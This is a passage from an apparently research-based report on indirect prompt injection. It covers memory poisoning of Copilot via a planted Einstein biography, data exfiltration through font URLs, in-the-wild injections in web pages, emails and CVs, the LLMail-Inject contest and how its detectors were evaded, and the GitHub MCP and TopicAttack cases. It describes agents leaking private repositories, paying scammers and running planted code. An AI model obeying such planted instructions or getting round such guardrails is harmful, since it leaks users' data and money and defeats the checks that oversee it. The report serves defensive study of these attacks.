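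Rehberger's most serious demonstration used a short biography of Albert Einstein with an instruction planted in the middle. The user uploaded the document and asked for a summary. Copilot wrote a normal one, then asked whether the information about Einstein had been helpful. Either yes or no would trigger the planted instruction, and when the user answered, Copilot stored a new rule in its memory.

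Whenever the user mentioned a password or code in a later conversation, the rule required Copilot to display it in a preview page that loaded a font from Rehberger's server, and to include it in the font's address. The browser would send the password or code to the server when it loaded the font, much as it had sent data out when it loaded EchoLeak's image. Microsoft's content security policy was stricter about images than about fonts. The policy also varied between Microsoft applications, so a leak that failed in one might succeed in another.

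Rehberger calls this use of a condition "delayed tool invocation" and reports that it often gets past guardrails that would stop an immediate request. It probably worked here because Copilot changed its memory just after a genuine message from the user. A check on whether the user had asked for something would at least have found a recent reply, even though the user was only answering a polite question about Einstein.

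Conditional instructions also create problems for defences that test a document before the model uses it. The biography would probably pass the secret-string test that Liu and colleagues examined, because the planted instruction stays inactive when nobody answers yes or no. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) make this point about conditional injections in general. They classified the Einstein attack along nine dimensions and noted that it was meant to leave the user's task intact, so a user who checked the summary would have found nothing wrong with it.

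### How untrusted text becomes trusted

The Einstein attack continues after the document is gone. In the notation of Damianakis and Psounis, the context window in the first conversation is

C₁ = ⟨s, u₁, d₁⟩

where the data d₁ includes the biography and its planted text x. Copilot follows x and writes a rule m to its memory. In a later conversation the context window is

C₂ = ⟨s, u₂, d₂⟩

where u₂ is a new question and d₂ includes m but not the biography. A filter that looks for malicious documents has nothing to find in C₂, and deleting the biography would make no difference.

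The rule also no longer carries a record of where it came from. In the first conversation, x is a sentence in an uploaded file, but in the second, m is a statement about what the user wants, listed alongside preferences the user did express. Microsoft's *AI recommendation poisoning* (2026) describes how the assistant then treats the planted instructions as the user's legitimate preferences.

According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary of vendors' rules, memories that an assistant extracts automatically have no authority, like the documents they may have come from, while settings that the user has chosen rank with the user's own messages. An injection stored as a preference can therefore gain the same authority as the user's messages, unless the system records how it acquired each memory.

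This is a problem even for information-flow control, a type of defence that limits what untrusted text can make an assistant do. It could treat the biography as untrusted and restrict its influence on sensitive actions. But Chang, Nikolić and colleagues point out that the assistant may later retrieve the stored rule as trusted guidance, which the defence would not restrict. They don't consider this a fault in information-flow control itself, but conclude that an assistant with a memory also needs controls on what enters the memory and how it is used later.

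Few tests would reveal the gap. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues examined nine sets of benchmark attacks, and most of the sets consist largely of unconditional instructions that don't try to change the assistant's memory. A defence can do very well on them without being tested against anything like the Einstein document.

### Repairs, and what attackers have done

Rehberger told Microsoft about the preview-page leak in October 2025 and sent the full attack, including the stored rule, in November. Microsoft said in December that it had fixed the memory flaw, and it closed the leak in March 2026. Rehberger suspects that the memory fix consists of extra training and stricter blocking of suspicious content, which would make the attack harder but not impossible.

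Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), which credits Rehberger with finding the problem first, describes the protections in place by June 2026. Classifiers inspect a memory for injections before Copilot saves it. Another check compares each explicit attempt to save something with what the user was trying to do. That check should have a good chance of catching the Einstein rule, since someone who says a summary was helpful hasn't asked for special treatment of passwords. Microsoft's principles for the future are that a memory should carry a record of its origin, and that a system should check it again for tampering before using it. Software outside the model, not instructions in a prompt, should also control access to memories.

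Rehberger would go further and have the assistant suggest each memory for the user to approve, unless the user's original message clearly asked for it. This would make the feature less convenient, and some users would approve suggestions without reading them, but they could at least see a suggestion to send passwords to an unknown server.

He also objected that administrators had no record of changes to the memory, quoting Microsoft's documentation from April 2026. Two months later Microsoft wrote that its audit logs do record when Copilot updates a memory, though it may have added the logs in the meantime. The logs matter because the usual responses to a compromised account may not help. PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* describes a separate 2026 case in the consumer version of Copilot, where logging out all of a user's sessions did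 not always remove the planted instructions.

Neither Rehberger nor Microsoft reports that any attacker used the Einstein technique on a real victim, but simpler attempts to plant memories are already happening. Particle.news' *Microsoft Warns 'Summarize With AI' Links Are Poisoning Assistant Memories* summarises a 60-day review in which Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts connected with 31 organisations in 14 industries. The prompts were hidden behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with an AI assistant. Clicking a button opened the assistant with a message already filled in, and the message could include an instruction to remember something that would bias later recommendations. The figures do not show how many memories the prompts changed.

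## Hidden instructions found on websites, in phishing emails and in CVs

EchoLeak and the Einstein document were demonstrations by researchers. Other people plant instructions too, and several teams have searched for them on web pages, in phishing emails and in job applications. The teams have learned a fair amount about how often people do this and what they ask for, but much less about whether the instructions work.

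Many of the reports come from security vendors, including Forcepoint, Zscaler, Barracuda and Sublime, which benefit if customers think the threat is serious. Google also has an interest, since it makes AI assistants that attackers might target. The best independent evidence comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, who are mostly academics.

### About one in 100,000 web addresses

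Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, many of them variants of the order to ignore previous instructions. After checking the 27,860 matches, they counted 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages. The other matches included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, which use the same phrases.

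That is about one injection per 100,000 addresses. Some pages contain several, so only about one page in 124,000 has any. An assistant that read a hundred random pages a day would come across such a page about once every three and a half years. But assistants don't read pages at random, and attackers can push their pages up the search results for subjects they choose.

The true rate is probably higher, because the search could miss injections that are worded unfamiliarly, written in other languages, placed inside images or behind a login, or shown only to AI agents. It would also have missed the EchoLeak email, which didn't mention AI or earlier instructions. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to replace the model's task, but they searched largely for phrases that do this.

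Site operators planted 80.6% of the injections, often in HTTP headers, which are technical information that a server sends with a page and a browser doesn't display. Another 17.6% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. About two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection at that time.

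Google searched the same archive and reported its results in April 2026. It first looked for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage belonged on its page, and had people check the results. It found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. But it didn't publish the underlying numbers, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive's monthly editions also vary between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

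### Pranks, protests and a few attempts at theft

Google described the main kinds of injection but didn't publish a count for each. Some were pranks, such as an order to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, others wanted assistants to recommend their business, and others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

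Google classed only data theft and destruction as malicious. It found a few attempts at data theft, and the example it shows is a site author's experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Some pages contained instructions for assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought such a simple instruction was unlikely to work.

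Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from two services that scan internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387, and counted how many had each aim. Some injections have more than one aim, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the model's output or disrupt its system | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
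| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 0.1% |

Khodayari and colleagues label the largest group offensive, but nearly all of its injections are requests for random numbers or other useless text. Their main targets are scrapers, programs that copy web content in bulk, and many site owners may therefore see them as self-defence. Only 157 injections in the group contain a destructive command or something similar.

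Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an April 2026 Forcepoint report, describes web pages containing instructions for AI agents. One page gave agents a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps for completing the payment. Another tried to direct donations to the attacker, and a third contained a command to delete files, in text visible to human visitors. Sewani calls the PayPal page a weapon ready for use and writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but he doesn't report testing any of the pages on an AI system.

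Some of the ten look more like jokes. One calls for a poem about corn, and another for the word "cows" to be repeated throughout the summary. A page that requests a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise, so it may be part of a puzzle.

Sewani also found the same wording on several sites and suspects organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their injections, but no evidence of coordination. People may be copying phrases they have seen online. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

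Three months later, the security company Zscaler traced a payment scam aimed at AI agents to a GitHub account and, as SC Media reports, found ten code repositories connected with similar sites. These sites tried to get agents to make small payments, for example to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis.

### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and tested them on 13 models, asking each model to summarise the page containing the injection. They presented each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. This is far below the rates Geng and colleagues found for injected tasks tailored to each document, though the two tests differ in many ways.

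Models obeyed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text, but only 1.1% when they received its HTML code. Small models obeyed 8% of the time on plain text. The HTML can show that a passage is invisible to human visitors, and converting the page to plain text removes this clue. The real risk with plain text may be higher than these figures, because the conversion normally removes comments and headers, so in some runs the model may never have received the injection.

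The low rate for HTML is also less reassuring than it looks, because a fifth of those runs ended in an error, usually when the page was too long for the model. In six runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These runs tested only summaries, and an agent that can spend money might behave differently. Zscaler built such an agent and ran it in an isolated test environment with 26 models against two live scams. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in both scams the attackers had manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their site.

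The first site posed as documentation for a piece of Python software. It told coding agents that fixing an error required a $3 licence key and explained how to buy one with cryptocurrency. Four of the 26 models paid, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. The payment would have looked to the agent like a step in the programming task.

The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a slightly misspelled address. It contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the site legitimate when they had no trusted information about the real one. When Zscaler also gave the models the genuine site, none of them made this mistake.

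This suggests that some injections work because the context window lacks the information needed to check them. Without the genuine site, a model could compare the attacker's claim only with what it learned in training. Even a model that refused every instruction in third-party content could accept the claim, because the user had asked it to assess the site and the site's text is relevant evidence. A developer could have the agent look up a company's official address in a source that the site's owner can't edit. But only two models made the mistake, so the test is weak evidence of how often this check would help.

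### Emails for the reader and the assistant

On 7 October 2026, the email security company Barracuda published its analysis of a phishing campaign aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample email looked like ordinary internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It had a password-protected attachment, which security software can't easily inspect, and included the password in the message. A recipient who opened the attachment would have lost login details or installed malware.

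The email also contained a hidden instruction for the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox. EchoLeak needed an assistant with access to confidential data, whereas this attack needs only one that the recipient trusts. The assistant doesn't have to open anything or send any data, because the recipient's own actions cause the harm.

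Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and the magazine didn't report that any assistant obeyed the instructions. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, describes a laboratory test by Forcepoint in August 2026 in which hidden text controlled an email summariser. But the summariser had no guardrails, so the result doesn't show how a commercial assistant would respond.

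Another trick is to pad a phishing email with harmless text, rather than instructions, in a font too small to read. Sublime, which also sells email security, found one such email that contained an Adidas newsletter and another that contained an entire romance novel. The attackers apparently hoped that the large share of innocent text would lead an AI filter to let the email through. Luke Wescott, an engineer at Sublime, told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen different cases in one week, but said, "We did not see it work".

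These emails don't give the model any orders, so they aren't prompt injections in the usual sense, and a detector that looks for orders would miss them. A filter could instead ignore text that a person can't see, or treat a hidden novel as suspicious.

### Hidden text in job applications

Some CVs contain hidden instructions. Akdemir and Levy (2025), in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, give examples from real CVs on the job site Indeed, where both work. Most tell the model to disregard its instructions and call the applicant an excellent candidate. In every case they identified, the text was white and in a very small font, so that human recruiters wouldn't notice it. They don't report how many CVs contained such text. They point out that an applicant may not know about it, because a CV-writing tool could have added it.

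Akdemir and Levy then tested injections of this kind on a system that compares a CV with an employer's criteria. A model scores the CV on each criterion from 0 (no evidence) to 4. Each of the 1,200 experiments combined one of ten injections, one of five OpenAI models and one of 24 prompt setups, and used the same 50 pairs of jobs and candidates. An injection counted as successful in an experiment if it reduced the share of zeros by a statistically significant amount. The success rate is therefore a share of experiments, not of CVs, and an injection that helped only a few candidates could count as a failure.

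| Model | Successful experiments |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% |

Giving the AI a reason mattered more than ordering it to ignore its instructions. An injection that combined this order with a claim that the candidate met every requirement, much like the text in the real CVs, succeeded in 16.7% of experiments. Adding a claim that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate raised this to 46.7%. But a plea about the candidate's charity for homeless children succeeded in only 8.3%.

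Without a warning about injections, the hidden instructions succeeded in 48% to 54% of experiments that used the system's normal output format, depending on how the prompt presented the CV. The best defence reduced this to 4%. It marked the CV as untrusted and told the model, before and after the CV, that someone had hidden instructions in it. The warning can be included with every CV, even honest ones. Akdemir and Levy found that this caused no problems for four of the five models, but o4-mini sometimes refused to produce any scores.

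With this defence, the only two successes were against gpt-4.1-nano, but the ten injections were fixed in advance and none was written to counter the warning. A real applicant would find it hard to write an injection that countered it, because employers rarely reveal how a screening system scored a CV.

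## LLMail-Inject: a public contest against a defended email assistant

In LLMail-Inject, a public competition, contestants could rewrite their attacks as often as they liked, and after each attempt they learned how far it had got. Researchers call such people adaptive attackers. The injections in the CV experiments, by contrast, stayed the same whatever the defence did. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people made 461,640 submissions between December 2024 and April 2025, containing 208,095 distinct emails. About 3,000 of those emails, or 1.4%, got past the defences and made an email assistant do what the contestant wanted.

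### One email and a fixed question

The target was a simulated assistant that answered questions about a user's inbox and could send email through a tool. Contestants could influence it only through the subject and body of one email placed in the inbox. A simulated user then asked a fixed question that had nothing to do with sending email, and the contestant won if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address. The assistant's system prompt told it to send email only when the user clearly asked, and never because of something in a received email. Every successful attack therefore broke one of the developer's rules as well as departing from the user's request.

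| Scenario | User's request | Emails the assistant read | What it had to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the two latest emails | Two, with the attacker's last | A fixed word |
| 2 | Summarise the ten latest emails | Ten, with the attacker's in the middle | A fixed word |
| 3 | A question about a project | The ten most relevant, chosen by a search | A fixed word |
| 4 | A question about a budget | The ten most relevant, chosen by a search | A profit forecast from another email |

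In the last two scenarios, the search first had to retrieve the attacker's email, as in EchoLeak. In every scenario, the email had to avoid detection and get the assistant to call the tool in the right format, with the right recipient and contents. Contestants saw which of these stages they had passed, but never the assistant's answer. The organisers told them which defences they faced and pointed them to published descriptions, but kept the system prompt, the exact markers and the tool's name secret. Real attackers rarely get such detailed feedback, although many could buy the same product and practise on their own inbox.

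The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft, or GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to rank instructions by their source. The first phase had 40 challenges, one for each combination of four scenarios, two models and five defences. After eight weeks the organisers strengthened the defences and ran a five-week second phase, with 24 challenges based on the first two scenarios.

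### How the five defences work

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. The application puts the request and the emails between separate delimiters, which contain random characters so that an attacker can't easily forge them. It also replaces the spaces in the emails with a short random string and instructs the model not to follow anything written that way. This marking gives little protection against text in languages written without spaces, such as Japanese, and one of the top-ranked teams exploited this.

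Prompt Shield is a text classifier that Microsoft trained on private data. It scores a text, and the application blocks anything above a chosen threshold. The contest did not use PromptShield, a separate academic detector with almost the same name.

TaskTracker looks at the model's internal activations instead of the words. It records the activations before the model reads the emails (h₀) and afterwards (h₁), then applies a linear probe to the difference:

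score = w · (h₁ − h₀) + b

The weights w and b come from training. A high score suggests that the emails have changed the model's task, which ordinary emails shouldn't do. Rewording an injection helps the attacker only if the new wording also changes the activations.

The fourth defence is a judge, a second language model that checks whether any of the emails contains an injection. Its prompt includes a note that business emails often contain harmless requests to the user, and an instruction to look for text meant to interfere with the assistant's work. A judge can use context that a small classifier would miss, but it requires an extra model run and has to read the attacker's text too. One team's methods against it included imitating the format of its verdict.

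In the fifth set-up, an attack had to get past all four defences at once. The organisers tuned each detector to raise false alarms on fewer than 5% of harmless test emails.

### From 371,000 submissions to 3,000 successes

In the first phase, 362,000 of the 371,000 submissions reached the assistant, and 180,000 of those set off no detector. The assistant called the email tool in response to 7,200 of the undetected emails. It used the right recipient in 6,100 of those cases, and both the right recipient and the right contents in 3,000, or 0.8% of all submissions.

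The assistant was much more likely to obey emails that a detector had flagged. The organisers let it process these emails anyway, and it called the tool for 34,000 of the 183,000 (19%), compared with 4% of the undetected emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off for the attacker, since wording that gets a model to obey is also easier to detect.

Part of the gap probably has other causes. Some contestants sent harmless emails to see how a defence would respond. The undetected emails also include everything sent against Spotlighting alone, which makes the model less likely to obey injected instructions but never flags an email.

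Of the flagged emails, 21,400 met every other condition for success. Without the detectors, 6.6% of submissions would have succeeded instead of 0.8%. The detectors' benefit may be larger, because contestants who faced no detector wouldn't have had to disguise their instructions.

### Which defences held up

The success rate per submission is a poor way to compare defences, because one team might send thousands of variants to a single challenge. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated a team success rate, which is the number of teams that solved a challenge divided by the number that tried it. The table gives this rate for scenario 4 with GPT-4o-mini. The average number of failed attempts covers all scenarios and counts only teams that eventually succeeded.

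| Defence | Teams that beat it | Failed attempts before first success | Attacks detected in a later replay | False alarms on real email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 4.0% |
| Judge model | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All combined | 16.6% | – | 99.8% | 10.0% |

For the replay, the organisers reran the detectors on the 25,323 distinct emails from the first phase that had made the assistant call the tool. They may have used stricter thresholds for Prompt Shield and TaskTracker than in the contest, so the last two columns may describe different settings. Most of the organisers worked at Microsoft, but they are unlikely to have favoured its classifier, which did worst on every measure except false alarms.

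The judge detected 99.4% of the attacks in the replay, yet nearly a third of the teams that faced it in scenario 4 got an email past it. Both can be true because a team needs only one email to get through. If each working attack independently has a 0.6% chance of evading the judge, a team that sends about 115 of them has an even chance of getting at least one through. Attackers can also produce variants with little effort. One top-ranked team had a language model rewrite an email that already worked, and reported one success for every 10 to 15 variants.

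For every detector, the standard deviation of failed attempts was larger than the average, so some teams must have needed far more attempts than others. The averages also leave out teams that gave up, which probably makes the judge look easier to beat than it was.

Combining the four defences helped, but 16.6% of teams still beat them all. Only about 4% would have done so if success against each defence had been independent of success against the others. Two teams reported that an email that got past the judge usually got past Prompt Shield and TaskTracker as well. Stronger teams were probably more likely to attempt the combined challenge, which would also raise the figure.

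Spotlighting seemed to stop almost every attack on Phi-3 when the assistant read ten emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't handle the unusual formatting, in which case it may not have been much use to the user either. They consider GPT-4o-mini the more realistic test, where more than half the teams that tried scenario 4 got past Spotlighting.

GPT-4o-mini was generally harder to attack than Phi-3, possibly because it was trained to rank instructions. Surprisingly, it was hardest to attack in scenario 1, where it read only two emails. This training may work less well on longer inputs, so a developer who tests an assistant only on short inputs could overestimate its resistance to attacks.

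### The second phase

For the second phase, the organisers had a language model improve the judge's prompt using successful attacks on the judge. They updated Prompt Shield and TaskTracker, added delimiters and a warning to every challenge, and removed imitations of the markers that separate turns in a conversation. They also blocked sentences resembling those in successful attacks from the first phase.

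No team beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. On Phi-3, a leaderboard from this phase shows that three teams beat the combination in scenario 1, compared with 23 that beat Prompt Shield on its own. The organisers changed everything at once, so they can't tell which changes mattered. The second phase was also shorter, and at least one of its top-ranked teams had only six days to compete.

The attacks seem to have become harder to recognise from their text. The original Prompt Shield detected 60.4% of the first-phase attacks that triggered the tool, but only 42.5% of those from the second phase. The updated version's detection rate fell from 67.8% to 48.7%. The rate for a version of TaskTracker that used the newer model Phi-4 rose from 88.1% to 99.8%. This may be because the second-phase emails looked more innocent but still had to change what the model was doing.

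### What attackers wrote when they could see the defence

Damianakis and Psounis used their six classes of construction to compare 4,000 email templates from the contest's first phase with the 4,663 templates from published benchmarks. An email can belong to several classes.

| Class | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
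| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

Contestants disguised the source of an instruction, hid its wording and gave reasons to comply much more often than benchmark designers did. They also combined methods more often. About 77% of benchmark templates use only one or two classes of method, compared with 23% of contest templates.

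Correcting the language model's labels against human ones lowers the share of contest emails that use obfuscation to 63% and the share that use social engineering to 59%, but the differences from the benchmarks remain large. The sample comes from a single contest and overrepresents emails that triggered the tool. It also shows what contestants tried, and most of their attempts failed.

These figures don't give the share of emails that contained an order to ignore earlier instructions, which is only one kind of instruction manipulation. A filter tuned to such phrases might catch some of the contest emails, but it would miss misspelled, encoded or translated versions, as well as emails that relied on a forged conversation or a plausible office request instead. Benchmark tests could hide this weakness. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with few attack templates, a simple classifier cut the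 attack success rate to 8%, whereas Prompt Shield, a commercial product, missed about 40% of the working attacks from the contest's first phase.

The blocklist in the second phase was a more ambitious version of a phrase filter. For each sentence s from a successful attack, a language model wrote several paraphrases s₁, …, sₖ. The system measured the distance in meaning, d, from s to each paraphrase. It then set a separate threshold for s, equal to the largest of these distances:

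θ(s) = max over i of d(s, sᵢ)

A new sentence counts as a variant of a known attack if its distance from s is less than θ(s). The method's statistical guarantee covers only paraphrases from the same model, so it doesn't apply when a contestant expresses the idea differently or has a new one.

Contestants changed their approach between the two phases. A language model labelled the distinct emails that failed to trigger the tool, and the share it marked as unclear rose from 17% in the first phase to 43% in the second, mostly because the emails seemed to address a human reader. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that a defence should consider who an instruction addresses, whether it fits the current task and whether the user asked for the action. Such a defence could allow an email that asks the user to confirm a meeting but stop the assistant from confirming it unless the user asks.

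The contest emails also worked on models that the contestants had never targeted. When the organisers replayed them, 58% caused an unauthorised tool call on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting. On earlier agent benchmarks, GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, failed on 32% of the contest emails.

Newer models appear to resist attacks better, though the evidence is limited. The organisers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a list of techniques contestants used. Ten worked on GPT-5.2 and 90 on GPT-5.4-mini. Nobody revised the attacks after seeing the results, so an adaptive attacker could probably do better.

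### The cost of a stricter filter

To measure how often the detectors flag harmless email, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran them on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron. Prompt Shield flagged none, the judge flagged 5% and the detectors together flagged 10%, which the organisers consider too high for a real product. Combining the detectors raised detection in the replay only from 99.4% with the judge alone to 99.8%. An operator might still accept the extra false alarms because the combined defences were about twice as hard for contestants to beat.

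Most alarms would be false because injections are rare. If one email in a thousand contained an injection, which is probably more than most inboxes receive, the combined detectors would flag about 100 harmless emails for every attack. Users or administrators who had to review them all might soon start ignoring the alarms.

The harm from false alarms also depends on how the application responds to them. In three of the four scenarios the assistant read ten emails at once, and the judge's original instructions were to flag the whole batch if any email looked suspicious. If each harmless email has a 5% chance of triggering the judge, independently of the others, a batch of ten has a 40% chance of a false alarm, and at 10% per email the chance is 65%. Checking emails one at a time would let the application remove only the suspicious one, but an attacker could then try to spread an instruction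 across several emails.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested a similar trick. Security teams use language models to summarise logs, or records of network activity. Outsiders can plant instructions in the logs because public services record some of the text that visitors send. On three commercial models, planted instructions succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Instructions succeeded 76.4% of the time when they were split across several log entries to get past filters that check each entry separately.

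Karanjai and colleagues then combined an input filter, a stricter prompt and an output check. This reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still worked. If attempts were independent, eight would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success, and a visitor to a public service may send many more messages than that. The researchers recommend that people continue to oversee decisions that affect security.

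### A warning that came too late

A detector also has to act before the assistant does. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a 2026 test of Manus, an AI agent that can read a user's Gmail. Researchers at Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus warned the user. According to the researchers, the agent had already begun to follow the instruction when a security check stopped it. They then disguised harmless code in another email. Manus ran the code on its server and warned the user only afterwards.

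The flaw can no longer be exploited, but it shows that the contest's scoring was generous to the defence. The organisers counted every flagged email as a failed attack, even if the assistant had called the tool correctly, which assumes that detection comes in time to stop the attack. If their detectors had been as late as the warning from Manus, the 21,400 flagged emails that met every other condition would also have succeeded.

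## Planted instructions that look like part of the task

GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code in repositories. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository to report a bug or suggest a change, and some developers have AI agents read those issues. In May 2025, two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs used an issue to make an agent publish private information.

In the demonstration, described in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the researchers set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pac-Man game. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus through the GitHub MCP server, GitHub's official connector for AI agents, and planted an issue in the public repository. Willison's post, also called *GitHub MCP Exploited*, shows how the issue began. The issue's writer praised the project, regretted that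 its author wasn't better known, and suggested reading the README files (introductory pages) of all the author's repositories and adding a new chapter.

The user then made an ordinary request about the repository's open issues. Claude read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. Anyone could now read the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

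The planted request resembled the work Claude was there to do. An agent that handles issues has to read suggestions from strangers and act on some of them. By default, the Claude app asks the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. Even a user who checked would have seen Claude reading README files and opening a pull request, which are normal steps in resolving an issue.

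GitHub couldn't fix this by patching the connector, which worked as designed. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, recommends a rule in ordinary code that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have prevented the leak however the attacker worded the issue, though it would also block legitimate work across two repositories. An attacker could still use an issue to get false information into the public repository.

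Levi, a researcher at Noma Security, reported a similar leak in *GitLost* (July 2026). GitHub had launched a service that runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. Levi wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. The agent had read access to the organisation's other repositories, and it posted the README of a private one in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi tried variations until he found a connecting word that got past them. The word made a further request sound like a continuation, which led the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing.

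Levi doesn't say how often the attack worked with and without that word, and neither demonstration includes an irrelevant request for comparison. The demonstrations show that an agent can follow planted instructions that look relevant, but they don't show whether the apparent relevance was the reason.

### On-topic and off-topic injections

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues define an on-topic injection as one that is meant to make an unauthorised change to the information or actions involved in the user's task. An off-topic injection redirects the assistant to an unrelated subject or activity. If a user asks for an invoice summary, a planted instruction to report a lower total is on-topic, while one to advertise a product instead is off-topic.

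Restricting an assistant to the actions its task requires can block many off-topic requests, but an assistant needs no extra action to give the wrong total when it summarises an invoice. Filtering is also harder, because the filter has to distinguish the planted sentence from genuine information about the invoice.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues class the GitHub attack as on-topic because the agent carried it out through the workflow that the user had authorised. Whether it is on-topic depends on how broadly one describes the task. They assume that the user asked the agent to resolve the issue, but in Invariant Labs' example the user only asks it to have a look at the open issues. That request doesn't cover opening a pull request, least of all one about the private repositories. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues faced the same problem when they had language models label attacks, and decided, for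 instance, that booking a flight and booking a hotel are different topics.

An injection can therefore be relevant to the user's task in its presentation, its aim or both. The GitHub issue presented a large, harmful change as a natural suggestion about the project. An attacker can also choose an aim close to what the user wants, such as an announcement with the wrong starting time. Researchers have tested these two approaches separately.

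### A gradual change of subject

*TopicAttack* (2025) tests whether models are more likely to follow a planted order when the text leads up to it gradually. In its main example, a user asks for the land area of Jacksonville, and the assistant retrieves a page containing an order to write an advertisement for coffee. The researchers thought models were less likely to follow the order because it was an abrupt change of subject. They kept the order but put an invented conversation between a user and an assistant before it, which moves from the page's subject towards coffee over five exchanges.

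In the notation that Liu and colleagues use for injections, with the injected data folded into the instruction sᵉ, the compromised document is

x̃ = xᵗ ⊕ r ⊕ (u₁, a₁, …, u₅, a₅) ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ m

Here xᵗ is the original document and r is a short false reply, as in fake completion. Each uᵢ is an invented user message and each aᵢ is an invented answer. GPT-4o writes this conversation, in which the first exchange is about the subject of xᵗ and the last is about the subject of sᵉ. The final part, m, is a reminder meant to make the model treat any later instruction as data. The attacker needs to know the document but not the user's question.

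In the workshop notes example, the invented conversation might move from the announcement to a sign for the door of Room 3, then to the sign's lettering, and finally to the word the attacker wants the assistant to print, which is still unrelated to the task.

The researchers compared this attack with the five simple variants on three small open models, four large ones and three OpenAI models. The table shows some of the success rates on 900 questions with retrieved passages. Two of the defences change the prompt. One repeats the user's request after the passage, and the other, Spotlighting, marks the passage as outside text. The third defence, SecAlign, trains the model to follow the user's instruction instead of a planted one.

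| Attack | GPT-4.1, no defence | GPT-4.1, request repeated | GPT-4.1, Spotlighting | Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign | Llama 3 8B, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 28.56% | 9.89% | 10.11% | 2.78% | 0.11% |
| Context ignoring | 40.22% | 5.56% | 2.89% | 4.22% | 0.22% |
| Escape characters | 44.00% | 9.22% | 12.67% | 4.11% | 0.11% |
| Fake completion | 63.44% | 9.78% | 26.78% | 1.89% | 0.11% |
| Combined | 98.33% | 16.22% | 17.33% | 1.67% | 0.11% |
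| TopicAttack | 100.00% | 61.89% | 98.56% | 90.67% | 0.44% |

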